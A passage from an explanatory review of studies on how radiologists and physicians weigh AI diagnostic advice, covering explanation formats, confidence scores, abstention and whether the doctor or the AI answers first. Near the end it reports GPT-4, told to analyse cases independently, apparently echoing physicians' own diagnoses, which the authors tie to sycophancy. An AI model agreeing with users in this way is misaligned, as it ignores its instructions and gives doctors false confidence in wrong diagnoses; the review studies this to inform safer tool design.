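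Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the format of the advice from its quality in two ways, with conflicting results. First, they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists' accuracy on these was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They note that this excludes the cases where AI support made more of a difference. Second, they analyzed all the cases, adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still did significantly better than the short answer (p = 0.016). With only 20 cases, however, that adjustment can't fully account for which cases each format got wrong. The experiment is good evidence that asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning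 produced the most useful advice of the three formats, but much weaker evidence that reading the steps helped radiologists judge the advice better.

It's also debatable whether the radiologists were reading a chain of thought. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, a 59-year-old woman has a painful blind eye and numerous masses in her liver. The step-by-step text gives the diagnosis, metastatic melanoma of the eye, in its first sentence and then lists the evidence. A language model writes from beginning to end, so evidence listed after the diagnosis can't have helped produce it. The short answer, which was supposed to have no explanation, goes through the findings before giving a diagnosis. At least in this case, the formats differed more in length than in whether they gave reasons. The step-by-step texts averaged 189 words and the short answers 63.

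No group of radiologists did better than GPT-4 alone, so the best format achieved augmentation without complementarity. The version of GPT-4 was from February 2024, so it was already old when the radiologists took part in November and December 2025. The study appeared in April 2026. A newer model would give wrong advice less often, but its remaining errors might be harder for radiologists to spot.

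### Accurate text with wrong advice

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, had tested written explanations more directly, by controlling how accurate both the advice and the explanations were. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students with training in chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, software suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was present. Twenty of the suggestions came with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the suggestion was right on 70% of them.

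Three experienced radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Combining those ratings with whether the advice was right gives four situations, which Kayser and colleagues named:

| | Explanation more accurate | Explanation less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | convincing | confusing |
| **Advice wrong** | misleading | revealing |

The "misleading" cases weaken the argument for explanations. A text can correctly describe a spot's size, position and ragged border and then name the wrong disease. A radiologist who checks the description will find it accurate, because the error is in the final inference. Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a relatively accurate text than when it came with no explanation.

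Averaged over all X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, they were 5.7 to 6.6 points more accurate with text than with the other two. People may tend to agree with written explanations whatever their quality, which would explain both results. Participants agreed with the software 67.3% of the time when it gave a text and 63.8% on average otherwise. In the dermatology study described earlier, written explanations also swayed lay people judging moles more than any other display did.

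Text and a heat map together did best when the accuracy of the explanation matched that of the advice (the "convincing" and "revealing" cases). In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. In the other two cases, the combination seemed to lower accuracy by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). Nobody knows during a real consultation which case applies, so a hospital can't show the explanation only when it will help. But it can have radiologists rate a sample of its software's explanations to find out how often accurate explanations accompany wrong advice.

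Participants' preferences were a poor guide to these results. On average, they ranked the software with text first and the software with heat maps last. They also judged the heat-map software to be 17% less accurate, although the same network made all the suggestions. They spent 43 seconds per X-ray with text, compared with 36 with no explanation.

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between trust and accuracy in a study of conversational AI, *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*. In the study, 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 lung cases. The AI's reasons appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or a text with key phrases highlighted, and each format was used with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the AI.

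| Format | Accuracy | Time per case | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 |

The formats did not differ significantly in accuracy. Doctors trusted highlighted text the most, and several liked it because it looked like the chatbots they already knew. The AI's reliability affected trust much more than format did, with trust averaging 4.66 for the reliable AI and 2.72 for the unreliable one. Reliability also affected how long the doctors took. With decision trees, they took 79 seconds when the AI was reliable and 107 when it wasn't, perhaps because they checked the branches more carefully.

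Accuracy was 97.5% with the reliable AI and 95.5% with the unreliable one, a difference of less than half a case per doctor. The doctors chose from only three diagnoses and were almost always right, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a format that helps people catch errors. A harder test with typed diagnoses, as in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, might have shown differences between the four formats.

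### Reasons a doctor can look up

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) concludes that in high-risk situations physicians are unlikely to adopt a language model's conclusions without transparent justification. But physicians can be satisfied by an explanation they haven't read critically, and some research has counted the resulting agreement with the model as a success.

For example, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, asked 28 health workers to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction. They measured

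weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

Someone who raises their estimate from 40% to 60% after the algorithm predicts a heart attack (100%) gives the advice a weight of 20/60, or 0.33. The health workers gave advice more weight when it came with an explanation. But the researchers used only patients whose heart attacks the algorithm had correctly predicted, so moving toward the advice always made an estimate more accurate.

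A reason is a more useful check if the doctor can verify it without relying on the model. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that users can hardly verify a model's account of itself without external sources. One remedy is to have the model search medical literature and cite what it finds. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, which does this with dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They tested it on 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

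How they used the advice depended heavily on whether the sources seemed to back it up:

| | At least one source seemed to support the advice | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right, first answer wrong:** physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| **Advice wrong, first answer right:** physician kept the first answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasize the bottom row. Physicians almost always resisted wrong advice that seemed unsupported, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the wrong one. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the support. Physicians who were already persuaded by an answer may have read its sources generously and rated them as more supportive.

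The physicians' response to the sources was still broadly sensible, because advice that seemed supported was right more often. In the disagreements in the table, the advice was right 121 times out of 144 (84%) when it seemed supported and 50 times out of 75 (67%) when it didn't. The larger loss came from rejecting corrections. The physicians ended up right in 141 of these 219 disagreements, but they would have been right in 171 if they had always taken the advice. The published counts imply that CORA's own answers were right about 87.5% of the time, almost five percentage points more than the physicians achieved with its help.

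These results offer some support both for the view that written reasoning gives experts something to check and for the view that it persuades them whether or not it is true. The physicians did check the reasoning, and this steered them toward better advice on average, but checking failed when a wrong answer came with a source that seemed to fit. This favors displays with short claims that a doctor can verify, such as a location on the image, a laboratory value or a passage in a guideline. Tests of a display should include wrong advice with reasons that hold up, because testing only errors with obviously bad reasons will make the display look safer than it is.

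### Evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

All these displays show an answer first and then the reasons for it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this is the mistake, because people who see a recommendation tend to fixate on it. Miller compares two friends who both have good judgment. Bluster always says what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering and then gives the evidence for and against it. When Miller described the two at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but this doesn't show that people decide better with Prudence's help.

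A tool modeled on Prudence would handle the spot on the X-ray like this:

1. The radiologist names the possibilities, such as cancer and an old scar. The software may help narrow them down.
2. For each one, the software lists the findings that support it and those that count against it. The ragged border favors cancer, and calcium favors a scar.
3. The radiologist adds what the software doesn't know, such as the unchanged X-ray from six years ago, and asks about another possibility if neither fits.
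4. The radiologist decides, without ever seeing a recommendation.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version on the *weight of evidence*, which measures how strongly a finding favors a hypothesis. In its standard form, it is

weight = log( probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true / probability of the finding if it is false ).

Suppose that 60% of cancers have a ragged border but only 20% of other spots do. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so the border is evidence for cancer. If 5% of cancers and 50% of other spots contain calcium, the ratio is 0.1 and its logarithm is negative, so calcium is evidence against cancer. If the two findings are independent within each group, their weights (the logarithms) can be added, which is the same as multiplying the ratios. The combined ratio is 0.3, so together the findings are evidence against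 cancer. This display shows the two findings separately, whereas the Grad-CAM map merged them into one warm patch.

In Le and colleagues' experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this evidence than with a recommendation or an explanation alone, and they relied on the AI less. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation, as expected when the AI gives no answer to follow. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a similar tool that shows evidence for and against several skin cancer diagnoses.

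The approach takes time and effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller proposes it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore, which excludes most of a radiologist's daily X-rays. GPT-4 and CORA were both more accurate than the doctors they advised, and hiding such a system's answer could cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevents. The evidence may also be wrong, and a language model can write a plausible case for almost any diagnosis.

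The ranked lists that did badly in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment look a little like Miller's proposal, since they gave arguments about several diagnoses. But GPT-4 chose and ranked the diagnoses, so each list still amounted to a recommendation. For the woman with the painful eye, who had a melanoma, the list put metastatic carcinoma first as the "best fit" and did not mention melanoma. A radiologist who suspected melanoma had no way to ask for the evidence about it.

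## Choosing what context to give: about the patient and about the model

No explanation can make up for an old X-ray that the software never received, so a designer also has to choose the context. It comes in three kinds:

- *patient facts* that the model did not receive, such as the old X-ray or a recent fever
- *model facts*, which are the same for every patient: the data behind the model, the inputs it uses, its measured accuracy and its known weaknesses
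- *case signals*, which suggest how far to trust the software on this particular X-ray, such as a confidence score or a message that it has no advice to give

Facts about the patient can change the diagnosis directly, while facts about the model and case signals can only help by changing how much weight the expert gives the advice.

### Patient history and AI predictions, tested separately

Radiologists often know things about a patient's history that the AI doesn't, partly because privacy rules make medical notes much harder to collect for training than images. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) separately measured the value of that history and the value of AI advice.

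In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the patient's history, the image with AI predictions, and the image with both. The history, which consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, can settle questions that the image leaves open. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image to give a probability for each finding on a list.

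For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to estimate the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared these answers with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists who had seen both the image and the history. A radiologist who said 30% when the specialists judged the finding to be present had an error of 0.7. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest, for which the average error was 0.22.

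Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI's predictions and then with them. These repeated readings showed how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changed with the advice.

The history reduced the average error by 4.0%, a statistically significant but small improvement of just under one percentage point of estimated probability. The AI's predictions did not significantly improve accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions could have helped, because a formula combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists did respond to the predictions. When they saw them, the average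 gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%.

The experiment found no sign that patient history helped radiologists more when they also had AI predictions, as it should have if it helped them tell good advice from bad. The history seems to have helped them read the X-ray itself. That is still a reason to show it, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it to help radiologists catch the software's errors.

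The true benefit could be smaller or larger than the measured one. It could be smaller because the five specialists had also read the history, so part of the gain may be agreement with people who had seen the same notes. It could be larger because none of the patients had an earlier X-ray, so the experiment left out the information that would identify the spot as an old scar.

### Counting the same evidence twice

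The AI's predictions failed to help because the radiologists combined them wrongly with their own judgment. Suppose the odds of cancer are 1 to 4, meaning one patient with cancer for every four without it, or a 20% chance. If a ragged border multiplies the odds by 4, they become 4 to 4, or 50%. A second, independent finding that also multiplies the odds by 4 raises them to 16 to 4, or 80%. But if the software warns of cancer because of the same ragged border the radiologist has already noticed, the warning adds no information and the chance should stay at 50%. A radiologist who counts it as a second finding ends up at 80%, which is 30 percentage points too high.

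Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' behavior with an equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds)

The AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction multiplies the odds, and the own odds come from the radiologist's reading without AI. A radiologist who updates correctly gives both full weight (b = d = 1) and adjusts the AI factor to leave out whatever they had already taken into account. The version that best fitted the data had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 and made no such adjustment. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence but gave it only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence deserves. Agarwal and colleagues call this low weight "automation neglect," the opposite of automation bias.

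These two errors have opposite effects, but they don't cancel out. For example, a radiologist might reach 50% on her own when the AI's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by 4. If she gives the prediction a weight of 0.26, she multiplies the odds by only about 1.4 and ends up at 59%. That is 9 points too high if the prediction only repeats her own finding, and 21 points too low if it is based on new evidence.

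She can also adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease, she sees a shadow and puts the chance at 70%, and the AI says 40%. If the AI evaluated the same shadow, its prediction is probably a reason to lower her estimate. But she may raise it instead, because 40% is higher than the usual 20%. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where correct updating would have lowered them.

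Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if the radiologist treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. Negative numbers mean errors became smaller.

| Effect of treating the prediction as independent | Share of readings | Actual change in error with AI | Estimated change with correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
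| Right direction, but too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighting the rows by their shares gives an actual change in error of almost zero. With correct updating, the error would have fallen by about 0.08, or roughly a third. The AI's predictions therefore contained much useful information that the radiologists lost when they combined it with their own.

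The equation was not part of the preregistered analysis, and no equation with two weights will describe every radiologist. But the argument that the radiologists updated incorrectly doesn't depend on it. Extra information cannot, on average, make someone who updates correctly less accurate, yet the radiologists became less accurate when they saw uncertain AI predictions. Agarwal and colleagues first released the work in 2023. A newer experiment on belief updating, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight.

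About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's predictions, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. According to a 2026 re-analysis by Daniel Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. This makes sense, because how much weight a radiologist should give the AI depends on both the AI's accuracy and their own. Unless training can correct the errors, Agarwal and colleagues would rarely show radiologists the AI's predictions. They would instead let the AI decide some cases and have unaided radiologists decide the others.

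### Telling experts about the model

The radiologists made these errors despite knowing a good deal about the model. Before starting, all of them read how it was built, how accurate it was on various findings and how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research. They also looked at 50 examples of its output, learned that it used only the X-ray and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Afterward, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Since everyone received the same briefing, the experiment can't show how much it helped, but it didn't prevent these errors. The ECG readers in Siena also gave too little weight to an algorithm that was better than they were, and the radiologists' errors are a reason to doubt that an accuracy figure alone would have fixed that.

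Telling an expert about a specific weakness of a model could be more useful than giving its overall accuracy, because it identifies the cases where the model is less reliable. The invented radiologist and her software disagree on 18 of 100 X-rays, and the software is right on 12 of these. Suppose she learns that the software does badly on images taken at the patient's bedside. Of the 18 disagreements, 7 are on bedside images, and she is right on 5 of them. The software is right on 10 of the other 11. If she trusts herself on bedside images and the software on the rest, she gets 15 of the disagreements right and 93 X-rays right overall, three more than the software alone. She has to be able to tell whether the weakness applies to the X-ray in front of her, so a general warning that the software can make mistakes would not help her choose.

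In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) randomly varied how much physicians read about a model. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed 420 American family and internal medicine physicians using a SMART (sequential multiple-assignment randomized trial) vignette design, which tells a story in stages and randomly assigns each participant a version of each stage. In this story, a fictional tool called MedAssist advised on a patient named Jess. Some physicians decided whether to prescribe an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, and others decided whether to refer Jess for an ADHD assessment. They read either more or less about MedAssist before it recommended for or against the prescription or referral.

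The amount of information made no significant difference to physicians' confidence in their decisions, their trust in MedAssist, or whether they thought it had improved Jess's care. Physicians who had used AI before, or knew a lot about it, rated MedAssist's effect on their confidence and the care they gave about 0.3 points more favorably on a five-point scale. This is only an association, because the study did not assign physicians their prior experience or knowledge. In an exploratory analysis, physicians deciding on a prescription trusted MedAssist less and relied more on their own examination than those deciding on a referral.

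None of these outcomes shows whether information about a model makes physicians more accurate, because Kim and colleagues did not score the decisions as right or wrong. The information could have helped even though average confidence did not change, since good information should make physicians more confident in sound advice and less confident in unsound advice, and the two changes could cancel out. The study is better evidence about adoption. A hospital probably won't win over reluctant physicians with a longer description of its software, though the physicians who agreed to take part (420 of the 10,000 sampled) may not be typical.

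### Advice labeled as AI or human

Physicians' ratings of advice can also differ from what they do with it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Do as AI say* by varying the stated source of the advice. The study used the same eight chest X-rays as the team's later experiment with arrows, but two of the eight suggested diagnoses were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, although some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

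The 138 radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when it carried the AI label, while the 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians showed no significant difference. The label did not significantly affect how often either group's final diagnosis was right. Both groups did much worse when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. On the two X-rays with wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both. Some of them would have been wrong without advice, but the experiment had no unaided group to show how many.

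A randomized study of internal medicine faculty also found that labeling advice as AI or human had little effect on decisions. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), the physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed they were reading. The two studies differ on ratings, perhaps because attitudes have changed since 2021 or because internists feel less rivalry with an AI consultant than radiologists do with software that reads X-rays. A hospital should still tell physicians when advice comes from software, but it can't expect the label to make them check the advice more carefully. Equal adoption is good only if the AI's advice is as sound as the specialist's.

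Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice was particularly harmful on two X-rays with abnormalities where doctors often miss them, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. A warning about the software's weaknesses might therefore work better if it also covered the doctor's own. Gaube and colleagues suggest letting physicians try a system on test cases chosen to show its strengths and weaknesses before they use it on patients. They did not test this, and they describe how to design it as an open question.

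### Showing the software's confidence

A confidence score can differ for each X-ray, while a weakness such as poor performance on bedside images applies to a whole group of them. In principle, this makes the score a better guide to when the expert should resist the advice, but much depends on how people interpret it.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists saw the AI's probability for every finding, which showed them how confident it was. The probabilities helped when they were close to zero, meaning that the AI was confident the finding was absent. When the probabilities were in the middle of the scale, the radiologists made more errors than they did without AI. If they had ignored these uncertain predictions and relied on their own reading, their accuracy would have been unchanged.

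Part of the problem may be that a prediction of 50% looks like "don't know." For a disease that affects 20% of patients, a calibrated prediction of 50% is a strong warning, because it raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1. A prediction of 20% would add no information. Showing the usual rate next to the patient's predicted risk could make this clearer, though the experiment did not test this. It also would not prevent double counting, because even if the radiologist understands the 50%, it may rest on a shadow they have already considered.

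The AI's predictions improved the performance of radiologists who had been uncertain about a case and worsened that of radiologists who had been confident that the finding was absent. A radiologist who is confident with good reason has little to gain from an uncertain prediction, and it can easily lead them to abandon a correct answer.

Other evidence on confidence is mixed. In the colon study, the software's apparent confidence was a fairly good guide to when to follow it, but in the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, displaying confidence did not explain which combinations of people and AI did well. One reason could be that poorly calibrated scores are less useful, and a model calibrated at one hospital may be poorly calibrated at another with different patients. Even a well-calibrated score can mislead when the expert and the software disagree, as in the invented set of 60 patients. A hospital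 can check for this by taking past cases where the two disagreed and counting how often the software was right at each level of confidence.

Gaube and colleagues give a reason to think a good confidence score could still help. Their physicians were significantly less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so someone who accepts wrong advice with some doubt might reconsider on seeing that the software's confidence score is also low. Gaube and colleagues also cite research in which people were more likely to follow sensible advice when it came with an indication of confidence. Wording may matter when the advice is text. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) cite work on information searches in which a model's first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance.

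### When the software gives no advice

Developers can also make software *abstain*, meaning it gives no advice when its answer is likely to be wrong or unhelpful. ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* describes a milder version, in which a virtual-care tool that is uncertain whether a patient needs the emergency department suggests only that the doctor "consider" a referral.

Suppose the software in the X-ray example abstains on the 10 images in 100 about which it is least certain, and that it would have been right on 5 of them. It's then right on 85 of the remaining 90, or 94%. If the radiologist follows all of that advice, she needs to get at least 6 of the other 10 right by herself to beat the software's original 90. This may be difficult, since the images that are hard for the software are often hard for her too.

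Experts could also be more willing to consider a model's advice if it sometimes abstains. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which physicians overrode more than 90% of automated alerts, often apparently because they were overloaded. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI advice because they found it too demanding to evaluate.

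Wolczynski and colleagues tested this possibility in a preregistered online experiment, after a pilot with 113 people. The 455 participants, all members of the public, made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each scenario had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. Nobody told them whether they had been right.

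One group had an AI that always gave advice. The other group learned that its AI would give advice only when it was likely to be useful. On two decisions, that AI displayed just "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
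|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skills highly (top 30%) | 38% switched | 53% switched |
| Everyone else | 73% switched | 68% switched |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two kinds of participants, but the five-point drop in the lower row could be due to chance. Before the first abstention, self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong accepted advice about equally often in both groups, 57% of the time with the AI that always advised and 61% with the AI that sometimes abstained. Afterward, acceptance fell to 41% with the AI that always advised and rose slightly to 67% with the one that abstained. Abstention therefore seems mainly to have kept these participants from losing interest in the advice.

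Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to lower mental effort, but in their own analysis this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed. Self-rated experts reported less effort with the abstaining AI (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale), while everyone else reported the same effort with both AIs. The other AI may also have irritated people, because it recommended the alternative good option where the first abstained, and so sometimes contradicted people who had already chosen well. Wolczynski and colleagues found that self-rated experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, but with only 115 self-rated experts across both groups, they could have missed a modest effect.

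The experiment differed greatly from hospital practice. The "experts" were people who thought they were good with money, and their actual performance on the decisions made no difference to how they responded to abstention. The advice was always correct, so accepting more of it could never do harm, and the AI abstained at random instead of on the cases it was likely to get wrong. Abstention therefore could not protect participants from wrong advice, which is its main purpose. An exploratory analysis suggests that self-rated experts also gave more correct final answers with the abstaining AI, but this follows almost automatically from accepting more advice that was always correct.

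Testing abstention for X-rays would require software that sometimes gives wrong advice, a rule that withholds its lowest-confidence advice, and radiologists who read the same images with and without that rule. Researchers would need to report accuracy separately for the images on which the software abstained. A radiologist who has come to rely on the advice might do worse on those images than one who never had any, and an overall average could hide the difference.

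## Choosing when the expert sees the advice

A hospital also has to decide when during the reading the software's advice should appear, and whether it should appear for every X-ray. In an *AI-first* design, the radiologist sees the software's mark before recording any judgment. In an *expert-first* design, she records a judgment, then sees the mark and can revise it. The hospital could instead show her the mark only when it contradicts her judgment, or divide the X-rays between her and the software so that neither advises the other.

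| Design | Error it should reduce | Cost in the expert's time |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | rejecting correct advice to defend an answer already given | one judgment per case |
| Expert-first | accepting wrong advice without thinking the case through | two judgments per case |
| Advice only on disagreement or suspected error | oversights by the expert | one judgment per case, and a second on flagged cases |
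| Routing each case to one party | giving advice too much or too little weight | none on cases the software decides |

### The case for judging first

The main worry about AI-first designs is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer. A radiologist who has just read "probable cancer" will look for signs of cancer, and she may find some in an ambiguous spot. But she can also anchor on her own first answer, so that once she has typed "old scar," she may defend it against a correct warning. The order therefore determines which answer acts as the anchor, and a designer has to guess which would do more harm.

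Designers who worry more about the software's answer often use *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice came with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The participants were members of the public making decisions about food, so the experiment did not show that the idea would work for doctors.

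In a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode likewise advises doctors to reach their own view of a case before turning to AI, and urges software makers to leave room for this in their products, according to Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainees in German general practice typically described working out their own diagnoses and then checking them with a language model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." But people are poor judges of what has persuaded them, so the recommendation needs testing in experiments that vary whether doctors see the AI's advice before or after forming their own view.

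### Accuracy in either order

In the first experiments to compare the two orders, doctors did better when they saw the advice first. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison in the knee MRI and ECG studies described earlier. The 12 radiologists read half of their 240 MRI scans in each order. The 44 ECG readers each worked in only one order, and the reliance patterns described above come from the expert-first group. The ranges below span the results for less and more experienced readers.

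| Task and display | Advice alone | Expert-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, advice only | 80% | 84–85% | 81–85% |
| Knee MRI, advice and heat map | 80% | 73–80% | 83–86% |
| ECG, advice only | 70% | 63–68% | 82–83% |
| ECG, advice followed by written explanation | 70% | 67–69% | 82% |

In both studies, experts were significantly more accurate when they saw the AI's advice before making their own judgment. In the MRI study, however, the order made little difference without heat maps. With heat maps, radiologists who judged first were less accurate than with advice alone, and the less experienced ones did worse than their own unaided accuracy of 77%.

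The ECG difference is large enough to be a little suspicious. The expert-first readers could have reached 80% by always choosing correctly between their own first answer and the advice, and the AI-first readers, who got the same advice, scored higher than that. Perhaps seeing a suggested diagnosis together with the tracing helped them find answers that they would not have reached alone and the advice did not contain. They may also just have been better readers. Readers were assigned to the groups at random, and the groups had similar expertise, but the AI-first readers never recorded an unaided answer, so nobody can check whether they were better without advice.

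Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors who commit to an answer then defend it. This fits the 102 corrections that the expert-first ECG readers rejected. It would also explain why the AI-first design helped most where the readers were weakest compared with the advice, since those readers lose the most by sticking to their own answers.

A more recent trial, with a language model instead of simulated advice, found a much smaller difference. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, up to six written cases to work through in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. The physician and the model each analyzed the case, and the model then described where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticized each diagnosis. The researchers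 assigned 27 physicians to see the model's analysis first and 43 to record their own first. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, judging the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% | not reported |
| Expert-first | 82% | 688 seconds |
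| AI-first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% | not reported |

Both orders led to significantly better scores than conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. The three-point difference between the orders was not significant (p = 0.22, 95% CI −1.7 to 7.6), and neither was the difference in time. The trial had enough cases to detect a difference of about ten points, so AI-first may still have a modest advantage, while any advantage for expert-first is probably very small. AI-first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the parts that affect a patient (p = 0.026), but this was one of several secondary outcomes and deserves some caution.

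Besides the order, the groups differed in how they saw the written comparison. AI-first physicians could choose whether to look at it, while expert-first physicians saw it automatically, except in the 10% of their cases where GPT-4 failed to display it. Six expert-first physicians didn't always follow the procedure. Without them, the expert-first group averaged 723 seconds per case, significantly longer than the AI-first group, by 92 seconds. An extra minute and a half is acceptable for a difficult diagnosis but too long for a radiologist with a hundred X-rays to read.

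Neither order reached complementarity. The 75% baseline comes from the expert-first group's own first answers, so part of that group's improvement may come from a second look at the case. After the physicians in this group consulted GPT-4, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### When the AI has seen the doctor's answer

In the expert-first design, physicians pasted their own answers into GPT-4 along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's, but they suspected from the transcripts that it didn't. Software that receives only an image wouldn't have this flaw.

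The researchers therefore checked 58 cases, 29 from each group, covering two of the six vignettes. When GPT-4 had been given the physician's three diagnoses, the list it was supposed to produce independently included all three in 48% of cases. When it went first, its list included all three diagnoses from an expert-first physician, whose answers it had not been given, in 3% of cases. The difference was smaller for next steps, where the overlap was complete in 52% of cases when the physician went first and 24% when GPT-4 did. The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing the transcripts, and 29 cases per group is a small sample, but a difference of 14 complete matches to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance. They connect it to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training can encourage when human raters prefer answers that agree with them.

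A second opinion is reassuring only if it could have been different. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right. An independent AI names the same diagnosis 80% of the time when the doctor is right and 10% of the time when the doctor is wrong. If the AI agrees, the odds that the diagnosis is right rise from 7:3 to (7 × 80):(3 × 10), or about 95%. Now suppose the AI sees the doctor's diagnosis first and repeats it half the time. It will agree 90% of the time when the doctor is right and 55% of the time when the doctor is wrong. Agreement then raises the chance that the diagnosis is right to only 79%, but a doctor who doesn't know about the copying will still feel 95% sure.

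A simple remedy is for the doctor to form a judgment first but keep it out of the prompt until the AI has answered. Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, suggests that hospitals buying a diagnostic tool ask the vendor to show the doctor and the AI each recording an impression before seeing the other's, and then to show what happens when they disagree.

### When the advice gets worse

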